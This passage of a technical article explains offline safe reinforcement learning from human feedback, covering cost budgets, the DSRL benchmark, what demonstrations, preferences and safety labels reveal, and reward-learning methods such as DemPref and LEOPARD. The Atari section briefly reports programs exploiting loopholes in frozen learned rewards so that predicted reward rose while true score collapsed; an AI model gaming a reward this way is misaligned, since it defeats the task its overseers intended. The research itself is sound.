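# Offline safe reinforcement learning from demonstrations, preferences and safety labels

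## Learning from logged data under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. It usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must instead learn a decision rule only from a fixed record of past behaviour. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the rule to keep harm, such as collisions or speeding, within a limit.

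Combining offline learning with a safety limit is most appealing where experiments can hurt people. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where a program can learn from the treatment histories of real patients, but no clinician would let it treat anyone while half-trained. Most methods for the combined problem assume that every recorded moment comes with two numbers, one for progress on the task and one for harm. For many real tasks, nobody can write good functions to produce these numbers. The research described here replaces those functions with human feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between recordings, and labels that mark behaviour as unsafe.

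### Return, cost and budget

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position, its speed and the surrounding traffic. An action is what the car does next, such as braking or steering left. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one whole recorded episode of states and actions, and a segment is a short contiguous piece of a trajectory.

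At each step, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The sum of rewards over a trajectory is its return. A step can also incur a cost, a number that measures harm or rule-breaking, and costs are summed in the same way. The cost budget, written *b*, is the highest expected total cost that the designer will accept.

Add the probabilities that determine which state follows each action, and the result is a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as

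$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \le b,$$

where π is the policy, τ is a trajectory that it produces, R and C are that trajectory's return and cost, and 𝔼 is an average over many trajectories. Many papers give later rewards and costs less weight during training, but the usual tests count plain sums.

The average matters a great deal, as a small invented example shows. Suppose that a log holds four drives and the budget is 25.

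| Drive | Return | Cost | Over budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | yes |
| B | 7 | 24 | no |
| C | 6 | 3 | no |
| D | 2 | 0 | no |

A policy that reproduces all four drives equally often has a mean cost of (40 + 24 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 16.75, which is well within the limit, although one drive in four is over budget. If a policy could choose freely among the four drives, it would get the highest expected return within the limit by driving like A about 59% of the time and like C the rest. Its expected return would be about 8.4 and its expected cost exactly 25, so it would meet the limit even though it went over budget on most trips.

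*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "safe". A trajectory is unsafe when its own cost exceeds the budget, while a policy is safe when its expected cost stays within the budget. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the expected-cost limit a soft constraint and distinguishes it from a stricter, hard constraint that forbids any violation at any step. Under a hard constraint, some states make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall has not yet violated the constraint, but no policy can prevent the crash. Most of the evidence on learning from feedback concerns soft constraints.

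### Why a fixed record makes learning hard

The simplest way to use a log is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions. For each recorded state, training raises the probability of the action that was taken. This needs no reward or cost labels, but without them the method can't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so the learned policy is about as safe as the data.

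Cloning has a second weakness, which appears even when every recorded action is correct. A small error by the cloned policy can put the car slightly closer to the kerb than any logged driver ever was, where the policy has no data on how to act. Levine and colleagues analyse how mistakes accumulate over an episode of H steps when a policy errs with probability ε in states like those in the data. At each step the policy may enter an unfamiliar state and then keep making mistakes until the episode ends, so the worst-case number of mistakes grows with H²ε. It would grow only with Hε if the learner could run its own policy and ask for the correct action in each state it reached, but offline learning rules this out. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the two terms are 100 and 0.1. In practice, policies often make fewer mistakes than these worst cases suggest.

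Improving on the data is harder than copying it. In the four-drive log, a better drive would combine A's return with C's cost, but the log contains no such drive. To find one, a method has to estimate what would have happened had the driver acted differently, and the log holds no direct evidence on that. Levine and colleagues call these counterfactual queries and identify the underlying difficulty as distributional shift, in which the method learns its estimates from one distribution of states and actions but the new policy uses them on another. Searching for the best action increases the problem because the search tends to select actions whose value the method has overestimated.

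Such errors do more harm under a safety limit. Liu and colleagues point out that in ordinary offline learning, a slight bias in the estimates rarely changes the overall result. With a threshold, underestimating cost turns off the penalty and produces an unsafe policy, while overestimating it produces an overly cautious one. They saw both problems in one method, CPQ, which penalises actions that look unsafe or unfamiliar. On one navigation task, its policies incurred almost ten times the permitted cost. On the driving tasks, they incurred almost no cost but earned less return than the worst drive in the data.

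The common remedy is to keep the trained policy close to a reference policy cloned from the data. Guo and colleagues prove that if a policy is close enough to the logged behaviour, its safety cost cannot be much higher than that of the logged behaviour, though the bound loosens as the two diverge. This guarantee is useful only if the logged behaviour was acceptable. If the log consists mostly of drives like A, a policy that stays close to it will have the same problem.

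Testing whether the remedy has worked can also be unsafe. Researchers run the finished policy in a simulator and count its safety violations, but a hospital or car maker without an accurate simulator would get its first reliable measurement from live use.

### Scores for comparisons, penalties for cost

Two pieces of mathematics recur in nearly every method that learns from feedback. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item is preferred to the other:

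$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}},$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are two segments and s₁ and s₂ are their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the score is the return, the model predicts that a judge who looks only at the task prefers B to C with probability 0.73, since the difference is 1, and prefers A to D almost always. Learning runs this backwards. The judgements are known and the scores are not, so the training procedure looks for scores that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. A segment's score is usually a sum over its steps, as in Haroon and Fleming's version, so judgements about whole clips end up training a function of single states. Only differences enter the formula: adding 100 to every score changes no prediction.

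The other device, the Lagrange multiplier, deals with the budget. Instead of maximising return under a separate limit, the method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - b\big),$$

where λ is a penalty weight that can never fall below zero. While the policy violates the limit, λ rises and cost hurts more; once the policy has room to spare, λ falls again.

In the example of the four drives, A has the best penalised score when λ is zero, but its cost of 40 breaks the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 0.1, A still leads with 10 − 4 = 6, against 5.7 for C. Just above 0.108, C takes the lead, and because its cost of 3 is well below the limit, λ starts to fall. If training goes well, it settles near the mixture of A and C described earlier. B is the best single drive within the budget, but it never has the highest score at any value of λ, because the penalty applies to average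 cost and gives no extra credit to a drive that meets the limit on its own.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most experiments in this area use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues built from 38 simulated tasks. It has one dataset for each task and over 75,000 trajectories in all. The tasks come from three simulators. In SafetyGymnasium (SafetyGym), small robots steer to goals, press buttons, push boxes or circle an area, and five walking or swimming robots move under a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym (BulletGym) has similar running and circling tasks with shorter episodes. MetaDrive simulates road driving at three levels of difficulty.

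Each step in a dataset includes its true reward and cost. In MetaDrive, cost arises from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. In the other two suites, it comes mainly from touching or entering forbidden areas and from exceeding a speed limit. The highest cost recorded for an episode ranges from 40 to 400, depending on the dataset.

Liu and colleagues generated all of the data without human control. They trained policies with several existing safe-learning algorithms under many different cost limits, pooled their trajectories, and thinned out near-duplicates so that the data would cover a wide range of returns and costs. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver model. A company's real logs would probably be less varied. In the goal, button and push tasks, the starting layout is random, so an unsafe policy sometimes gets a clear path by chance and produces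 a trajectory with high return and no cost.

Researchers rescale both measures to compare results across tasks. Normalised return is 0 for the worst return recorded on a task and 1 for the best. Normalised cost is cost divided by the budget, so a policy counts as safe at 1 or below. The four-drive cloner has a cost of 16.75 and a budget of 25, so its normalised cost is 0.67.

Cloning alone already shows how much depends on which data go in. Liu and colleagues cloned every trajectory in each dataset, then cloned only those within the budget, and averaged the results over each suite:

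| Suite | Datasets | Trajectories | All data: return, cost | Safe data only: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 14,498 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.52, 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 0.42, 2.06 | 0.18, 0.58 |

Both measures are normalised. Dropping the over-budget trajectories brings the average cost under the limit in every suite but lowers return, by more than half in MetaDrive. On one of the circling tasks, the policy cloned from safe data still incurred a cost 3.38 times the budget. The filter also needs a correct label for whether each trajectory in the log is over budget, and those labels are missing when nobody has written a cost function.

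Comparing normalised costs across papers requires care because the budgets differ. Liu and colleagues average over three budgets, which are 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. Haroon and Fleming use 20 for the speed-limited robots and 25 for navigation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses much tighter budgets of 10 in SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere. For a policy cloned from all the data on the four-legged "Ant" speed task, Liu and colleagues report a normalised cost of 3.72 and Keswani and colleagues report 12.19, though both correspond to roughly 125 units of cost per episode. Averaging over budgets can also make a policy count as safe when it breaks the strictest one. In SafetyGymnasium, a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode exceeds the budget of 20,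 but its three normalised costs average 0.73.

When the true rewards and costs are available, methods can now stay within the benchmark's cost budget. The method of Keswani and colleagues did so on all 26 tasks they tested, as did an earlier method, FISOR, though mostly with lower return. Both methods use the recorded cost of every step, and the problem is harder when those costs are missing.

### Where the "human" feedback comes from

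Studies of that harder case also mostly use DSRL, and compute the feedback from the recorded rewards and costs that they hide from the learner. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) draws 10,000 pairs of segments for each task and labels the segment with more recorded reward as preferred. A segment counts as safe if its recorded cost stays within a share of the budget proportional to its length. With a budget of 25 for a 1,000-step episode, the limit for a 100-step segment is 2.5. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) produces demonstrations similarly, by sorting recorded trajectories by return and cost and giving the learner ten high-performing ones and ten safe ones.

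Haroon and Fleming have a good reason to use the benchmark's cost function as the judge, since it lets them study the algorithm without the effects of a judge's mistakes. But it also makes every method look somewhat better, because the labels agree perfectly with the measure later used to test whether the policy is safe. A person watching a clip can misjudge a distance, and two people can disagree about how close is too close.

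Tests with real people have been small. Gong and colleagues collected human judgements on simulated driving at an intersection and through a U-turn, and also had people rate the trained policies. Seo and colleagues had one operator steer a wheeled robot around obstacles with a joystick for 114 episodes. Each policy trained on those recordings then drove the real robot in ten trials.

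## What each kind of feedback reveals about safety

Human feedback on recorded behaviour mostly takes one of three forms. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task, a preference is a choice between two recordings, and a safety label is a yes-or-no judgement on a single recording. Each leaves a different part of the safety limit unknown. The four drives from the previous section illustrate this. Drive A has a cost of 40, B 24, C 3 and D 0, and the budget is 25.

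### Demonstrations

A demonstration contains just states and actions, so it is evidence about safety only when paired with information about the person who produced it. Without that information, a learner given drive A as a demonstration will copy a driver who goes over budget. Researchers therefore supply a description with the recordings. Safe demonstrations come from someone who kept within the limit, and non-preferred demonstrations show behaviour to avoid. Unlabelled demonstrations are a larger pool that mixes safe and unsafe episodes without marking which is which.

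Even perfectly safe demonstrations don't show which of the avoided states are dangerous. If every recorded driver stays off the grass verge, the verge may be dangerous or just slow. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible when a learner has unlimited data of a given kind. If the data are trajectories from an optimal demonstrator, the reward in states the demonstrator never visits only has to be low enough that going there would not have been better. When the demonstrator is safe, these states include the dangerous ones, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't narrow down their rewards.

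Non-preferred demonstrations visit dangerous states, but a recording of a crash also contains hundreds of harmless steps, and the learner has to work out which steps were dangerous. A demonstration is also only bad relative to other behavior. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) normally treat a negative demonstration as worse than anything the learner's own policy does. In a cliff-walking test environment, the learner's own attempts could easily be just as bad, so they ranked the negative demonstrations below the positive ones but not below the learner's attempts.

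### Preferences

The meaning of a preference between two segments depends on the question asked. A task preference is for the segment that does the task better, ignoring safety. A safety preference is for the safer segment, ignoring the task. An overall preference is a single choice of the better segment, all things considered. Between drives A and C, the task preference is for A and the safety preference is for C.

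The overall preference depends on how the judge weighs return against cost. Suppose a judge scores each drive as its return minus *w* times its cost. At *w* = 0.1 the ranking is A, C, B, D, which puts A, the over-budget drive, first. A ranks last only when *w* exceeds 0.2. Someone who has only the rankings doesn't know *w* and can't tell whether a low-ranked drive was dangerous or just slow.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, calculate how heavily judges must weigh safety before overall preferences reliably respect it. Their judges have different goals but share a penalty *K* for each unsafe step. All of them will prefer every safe trajectory to every unsafe one if

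$$K > 2L\,r_{\max},$$

where *L* is the number of steps and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the largest task reward, positive or negative, that any judge attaches to a step. The worst possible safe trajectory scores −*L r*<sub>max</sub> and the best possible unsafe one scores *L r*<sub>max</sub> − *K*, so *K* has to cover the whole distance between them. For an episode of 1,000 steps with task rewards of up to 1, a single unsafe step must count for more than 2,000 units of reward. Real judges may well be less strict than that.

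Even when the penalty is large enough, a score learned from overall preferences still reflects the judges' goals. In a test where one group of simulated judges supplied ten times as much data as the rest, Lin and Brown found that the learned reward ranked safe trajectories above unsafe ones but overrated trajectories that suited that group. They also found that results were sensitive to the weight given to this reward when it was added to a new task's reward.

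### Why safety preferences cannot locate the budget

Asking only about safety removes the mixing problem but still leaves the limit unknown. Take two segments σ₁ and σ₂, each *H* steps long, with total costs C(σ₁) and C(σ₂). With cost as a negative score, the Bradley-Terry prediction depends only on the difference C(σ₂) − C(σ₁). Now add a constant *k* to the cost of every step. Each segment's total rises by *Hk*, and the difference becomes

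$$\big(C(\sigma_2) + Hk\big) - \big(C(\sigma_1) + Hk\big) = C(\sigma_2) - C(\sigma_1).$$

Every predicted probability is the same as before, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cost functions. But the cost of a *T*-step episode has changed by *Tk*, which can change whether the episode is within the budget. If the drives last 1,000 steps, a *k* of 0.05 adds 50 to each drive's cost and puts all four over the budget of 25, while a *k* of −0.02 subtracts 20 and puts all four within it. A designer who knows that the limit is 25 can't apply it to costs learned this way, because the zero point of those costs is arbitrary.

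Knowing the true costs would not be enough either to tell which of the four are acceptable without a stated budget. The safety order D, C, B, A is consistent with a budget of 2, which allows only D, a budget of 25, which excludes only A, and a budget of 50, which excludes nothing.

If the segments differ in length, the constant no longer cancels, because *k* times the difference in length remains. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons between segments of every length, including an empty one, could recover the reward of every possible step exactly. The empty segment fixes the zero point. But Gong and colleagues compare segments of equal length, as do Haroon and Fleming, and it would be odd to ask a person whether a clip is worse than no clip. Even if the comparisons did fix the zero point, they would not determine the budget.

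That proof also relies on judges making mistakes exactly as the model assumes. C and D differ by 3, so under the formula judges choose C over D about 5% of the time, and the learner can infer the gap from that rate. A and B differ by 16, so judges would choose A about once in nine million comparisons, and no realistic dataset would distinguish that gap from one of 100. If judges never err, the learner can infer only the order, even when the gaps are small. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. Preferences that researchers compute directly from recorded costs have no such errors, so they reveal only the order.

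Haroon and Fleming tested the effect of removing labels from their method, which ranks trajectories by a safety score learned from comparisons and then uses 200 labels to choose a cutoff in the ranking. The resulting policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks with the labels, but on four when extra preferences replaced them.

### Safety labels

A safety label is a yes-or-no judgement that one segment or trajectory is within the limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, express a label in the same mathematics as a preference, by treating it as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose cost is exactly the budget. If the learned cost Ĉ of that imaginary trajectory is set at zero, then

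$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{C}(\tau)}}.$$

Adding *k* to every step now changes the recorded trajectory's score, while the imaginary trajectory's score stays at zero. The constant therefore no longer cancels, and the labels determine its value.

The labels are "safe" for drives B, C and D and "unsafe" for A. They place the limit between B and A but don't rank the safe drives. B, one unit under the budget, gets the same label as D, which did no harm. Similarly, Haroon and Fleming note that a cost of 26 counts as fully unsafe, and a cost of 200 would get the same label. Preferences and labels therefore complement each other. A learner that already has the safety order needs only two labels here, one for B and one for A, because anything safer than B must also be safe.

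The order and the four labels together still don't determine expected cost, which is what the budget limits. If A's cost were 400 instead of 40, the order and labels would stay the same, but the average cost of a policy that reproduces each drive equally often would rise from 16.75 to 106.75.

Li and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because real costs are heavy-tailed. One collision often leads to more, so a few trajectories have far higher costs than the rest. The standard model tends to learn a roughly symmetrical spread of costs and underestimates the average. They learned a cost model from comparisons and trajectory labels, using the cost loss from Safe RLHF, a method for language models, and then trained policies against it. On a navigation task with a limit of 20, the policy's true cost was 26.97, compared with 20.70 for a similar policy trained on the true costs. Policies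 also exceeded the limit on two other navigation tasks, but on a speed-limited walking task the cost was 4.91, under the limit of 5.

Their remedy, the "dead zone", pushes the learned cost of every unsafe trajectory above a margin instead of just above zero. With a margin of 1, the cost on the navigation task fell to 18.50, but a margin of 2 made the policy too cautious. The labels don't determine the right margin, so someone has to choose it. The 18.50 result also relied on new labels collected during training. With only the labels collected beforehand, the cost was 22.70, still over the limit. All of these policies were trained in the simulator with the true task reward, so an offline learner would face a harder problem.

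Labels also depend on the budget used to assign them. Gong and colleagues labelled 20,000 segments from a task in which a rolling ball must stay within a speed limit and inside a boundary. About 20% counted as safe with a budget of 10, and about 40% with a budget of 40. If the budget changes, someone has to label the data again, but old safety preferences remain valid.

### Labelling steps, segments or trajectories

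A trajectory label gives one bit of information about perhaps a thousand steps, so the learner has to work out which steps caused the harm. Labelling every step solves this but requires a thousand judgements per episode.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses all three scales and counts a segment as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. It gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on single steps, because the more obvious method, multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe, gives values near zero for long segments. A thousand steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, for example, give a probability of 0.00004. Labelling steps by segment gives the wrong label to harmless steps in unsafe segments. Even with plenty of data, the classifier classifies a safe step as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments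 than in safe ones. The method therefore overestimates cost, which makes policies cautious. Only segments of one step are guaranteed to remove the error.

How detailed safety labels need to be depends on the kind of harm. Chirra and colleagues needed only whole-episode labels to train a simulated running robot that broke its speed limit on 0.06% of steps. They labelled individual steps in tasks where a robot briefly touches small obstacles. They also did so for motorway driving, because the early policies drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the learner no safe ones for comparison. Their learner knew the task reward and could collect new trajectories.

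The any-unsafe-step rule suits a hard constraint. A budget permits some cost, which is why Gong and colleagues give each segment a share of it in proportion to length. The shares add up to no more than the budget, so if every segment stays within its share, the whole trajectory is within budget. The converse is false. Divide each 1,000-step drive into ten segments, so that each has a limit of 2.5, and suppose that the costs fall like this:

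| Drive | Total cost | Where the cost falls | Unsafe segments | Trajectory label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | all in one segment | 1 of 10 | unsafe |
| B | 24 | 12 in each of two segments | 2 of 10 | safe |
| B, spread evenly | 24 | 2.4 in every segment | 0 of 10 | safe |
| C | 3 | all in one segment | 1 of 10 | safe |

Drive C gets an unsafe label for one brief lapse, although its total is only about an eighth of the budget. Counting unsafe segments makes A look as safe as C and safer than the first version of B. Nine of A's ten segments count as safe, so a method that clones safe segments will copy most of an unsafe drive, perhaps including the approach to the crash. In tests described in a later section, Haroon and Fleming found that cloning safe segments stayed within budget on only 2 of 15 tasks, while cloning safe trajectories did so on 12.

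### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single model for all of these kinds of feedback. The person chooses from a set of options, each option corresponds to a trajectory, and better trajectories are more likely choices:

$$P(c^* \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}.$$

Here 𝒞 is the set of options, c\* is the person's choice, ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, *r* is its reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two trajectories and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories that the person could have produced. When a person switches off a robot, the options are that the robot stops there or carries on.

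Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that should reach a goal without crossing a rug. From a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal, the robot can learn about the rug but not the goal, whereas it can learn about both from a demonstration, because the person could have gone elsewhere. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, a learner can multiply their probabilities and look for the reward that best explains all of them.

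A single reward function cannot fit both task and safety judgements when they conflict, as when A is better than D on the task but D is safer. The learner needs one function for the task and another for harm, and must know whether each judgement is about the task or about safety.

Limits can also mislead a learner. A driver who refuses to go over budget on any trip will always drive like B, the best single drive within the limit. As the previous section showed, no value of λ gives B the highest return minus λ times cost, so a learner that assumes this kind of reward would treat the driver's consistent choice as a repeated mistake. Jeon and colleagues define reward on whole trajectories, so a huge penalty for every over-budget trajectory would explain the choice, but the learner would then have to find out where the penalty begins.

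People may not use the budget when they make yes-or-no judgements. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so they model this feedback as a comparison with the trajectory the person expected. Li and colleagues use nearly the same formula but compare with a trajectory exactly at the budget. If expectations matter for safety labels too, someone who has just watched fifty crashes might pass a drive with a cost of 30, and someone used to drives like D might reject C. The labels would then show what the judge expected instead of where the budget lies. Chirra and colleagues chose their any-unsafe-step rule partly because they expected people to be less consistent when deciding for themselves how much harm is too much.

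For demonstrations, the learner also has to guess which options the demonstrator had. A driver who clips the kerb to avoid a cyclist looks careless if the learner wrongly assumes that the next lane was free. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Brown and colleagues argue that the set of possible trajectories is often too large to compute with, and that a single best choice can't express a ranking or a dislike. They therefore replace choices with partial orderings. The choice model fits safety preferences best, because the person sees both options on the screen and answers a fixed question.

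### What each kind of feedback costs

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. This is difficult with a robot arm, which Chirra and colleagues point out moves differently from a human arm. Li and colleagues describe comparisons as cheap, but Gong and colleagues call safety comparisons scarce and costly, and use only labels for safety. Asking several questions about the same clips also adds work. In their driving study, Gong and colleagues collected task preferences, safety labels and overall preferences in separate runs, reshuffling the clips each time so that one answer would not influence the next.

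| Feedback | What it identifies | What it leaves open | What it costs to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstration | Behaviour that kept within the limit | Whether unvisited states are dangerous; how much more cost is acceptable | A skilled demonstrator for every episode |
| Non-preferred demonstration | An episode to avoid | Which steps were at fault, and how bad they were | A record of failures, or someone to stage them |
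| Unlabelled demonstrations | What people or policies did, and how often | Which behaviour was safe | Little, if logs already exist |
| Task preference | Order of task performance | Everything about safety | One judgement per pair |
| Safety preference | Order of safety | The budget; in practice, the size of large differences | One judgement per pair, reusable if the budget changes |
| Overall preference | Order under the judge's own trade-off | The trade-off itself; whether a poor segment was unsafe or slow | One judgement per pair |
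| Step label | Which moments were unsafe | How severe the harm was; how many unsafe moments are acceptable | 1,000 judgements for a 1,000-step episode |
| Segment label | Which stretches broke a local limit | The unsafe step; whether the whole episode was within budget | Ten judgements for the same episode in 100-step segments |
| Trajectory label | Which side of the budget an episode fell on | The unsafe steps; the distance from the budget | One judgement, after watching the whole episode |

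## Fitting one reward to demonstrations and preferences

Demonstrations and preferences lack different information, so it is useful to collect both. The oldest way to combine them assumes that a single hidden reward function explains everything the person does. The learner looks for a reward function that makes both the demonstrations and the choices likely, then trains a policy to maximize it. The reward-rational choice model described earlier states this idea in general form, but working versions came before it.

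### Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations and preferences on nine video games. An expert game tester recorded a few episodes of each game, and a program learned to imitate them. The program then played the game while a judge compared pairs of clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long. A neural network learned a reward from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, the program trained on that reward, and the judge compared clips of the new behaviour. A full run used 6,800 comparisons. The judge was software with access to the game's score in most runs, and contractors in some.

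In one variant, Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to train the reward. They paired random clips of the expert's play with clips of the program's early play and recorded the expert's clip as the winner, without asking the judge. This helped in three games where a beginner rarely scores by chance, but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

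With only about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and preferences beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences without demonstrations led to no progress.

Ibarz and colleagues also took the rewards learned in successful runs, froze them, and trained new programs on them from scratch. In three games the new programs found loopholes, so their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. Programs soon abandoned such exploits when the judge kept comparing fresh clips, and persisted in them only when the feedback was frozen. Offline feedback is always frozen, so nobody would correct an offline learner that settled on actions the reward overrates.

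### Demonstrations first, then questions

Robots need methods that use less data. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. Learning the reward then means learning the weights, ω. At first, DemPref treats all weight vectors up to a fixed length as equally likely. After *n* demonstrations τ₁ to τₙ, the belief becomes

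$$P(\omega \mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega\cdot\Phi(\tau_i)\Big),$$

where Φ(τ) is the vector of feature totals for a trajectory and β expresses how far to trust the demonstrator. DemPref then shows the person two trajectories, asks which is better, and multiplies the belief by the probability of the answer under each set of weights. It designs each pair to be as informative as possible.

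In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions did as well as 30 questions alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing and 20 on a robot arm. But three demonstrations did worse than one on the arm, because it is hard to steer and poor demonstrations concentrate the belief around the wrong weights.

In a later version of the work, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, gave a proof that demonstrations should come first. It splits the information about ω into two parts:

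$$I(\omega;\, D, q) = I(\omega;\, D) + I(\omega;\, q \mid D),$$

where *D* is the set of demonstrations and *q* the answers. The demonstrations contribute the same amount whenever they arrive. But a learner that has already seen them can ask about whatever they left unclear, so the answers add at least as much as answers to questions chosen without them. For a single question this argument is exact. For a series, it also assumes that picking the best next question each time produces the best series, which need not be true. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, the advantage of starting with the demonstration was small but consistent.

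The theorem does not apply to a fixed log, because all the comparisons are already recorded and there are no questions left to choose. Multiplying the same probabilities in any order gives the same final belief.

### Joint training for language models

Developers usually train language models on human feedback in stages. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations, fit a reward to preferences, and then train the model on that reward. The reward therefore never uses the demonstrations. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both by maximising

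$$\alpha\,L_{\text{demo}}(\pi_\theta) + L_{\text{pref}}(R_\theta),$$

where R<sub>θ</sub> is the reward and π<sub>θ</sub> is the best policy for that reward, less a penalty for departing from the initial model. The first term is the log-probability that this policy would produce the demonstrations, the second is the Bradley-Terry log-probability of the preferences, and α balances them. To improve the first term, training raises the reward of the demonstrated text and lowers the reward of the model's current output.

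An invented example illustrates the advantage of joint training that Li, Zeng and colleagues derive for a simplified setting. Suppose people choose between answers X and Y, and X appears in 80 of 100 demonstrations but Y wins three of four comparisons. Staged training adds two separately estimated rewards, which multiplies the odds. The odds of X are 4 from the demonstrations and 1/3 from the comparisons, so the combined odds are 4/3 and the policy picks X 57% of the time. Joint training pools the counts and picks X with probability (80 + 1)/104, or 78%, so the four comparisons only slightly lower the 80% rate from the demonstrations.

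Joint training outperformed the staged method on language models from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. It also earned higher returns on three simulated walking and running tasks, where the demonstrations were good and the preferences compared mediocre trajectories. The staged method began with a well-cloned policy but failed to improve it. For the smaller language models, Li, Zeng and colleagues used preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, but graded the results with a single score. A higher score could therefore come from more helpful answers, less harmful ones, or both.

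### LEOPARD

LEOPARD, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2025, accepts more kinds of feedback: preferences, positive demonstrations, negative (non-preferred) demonstrations, and rankings within either group of demonstrations. It converts all of them into partial orderings, which rank some pairs of items but not necessarily every pair. Each preference is an ordering of two segments. Positive demonstrations rank above everything the learner's policy has done, and negative ones normally rank below it.

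For each item in an ordering, the model asks how likely a person would be to choose it from a set containing that item and everything ranked below it:

$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k < \tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}.$$

The loss is the sum of −log P(τᵢ) over all items and orderings, plus a term that penalizes jumps in reward between consecutive steps. With two items, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

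For the four drives, suppose C is a positive demonstration, A is a negative one, and B and D are the learner's own attempts. C must rank above the other three, and B and D must each rank above A. If the scores under the current reward are 4 for C, 2 each for B and D, and 0 for A, then with β = 1 the probabilities of these rankings are 0.78 for C and 0.88 each for B and D. The loss, ignoring smoothness, is 0.25 + 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.51.

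Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the reward agrees with every judgement. If the reward got one pair wrong, it would score the worse item at least as high as the better one. The better item would then have a probability of at most one half, so that pair's term alone would be at least log 2. No other term can be negative, so the total would also be at least log 2. The loss in the example is 0.51, so the reward must put all the drives in the right order.

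This condition is demanding because the loss is a sum. With 1,000 separate preferences, the reward must give the recorded answers an average probability of about 99.93%. LEOPARD's training loss is a weighted average, so a value below 0.69 is not enough to meet the condition. A reward that does meet it also fits any mistaken judgements in the data, because it agrees with every judgement.

The fitted reward also depends on the form of the likelihood. Brown and colleagues considered a simpler rule that requires only that at least one positive demonstration score higher than the learner's attempts. One very high-scoring demonstration can satisfy this rule while another scores below the attempts. Training also raises the scores of the highest-scoring demonstrations most, so accidental initial differences can grow. LEOPARD avoids this problem by requiring every positive demonstration to score higher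 than the attempts.

### How LEOPARD performed

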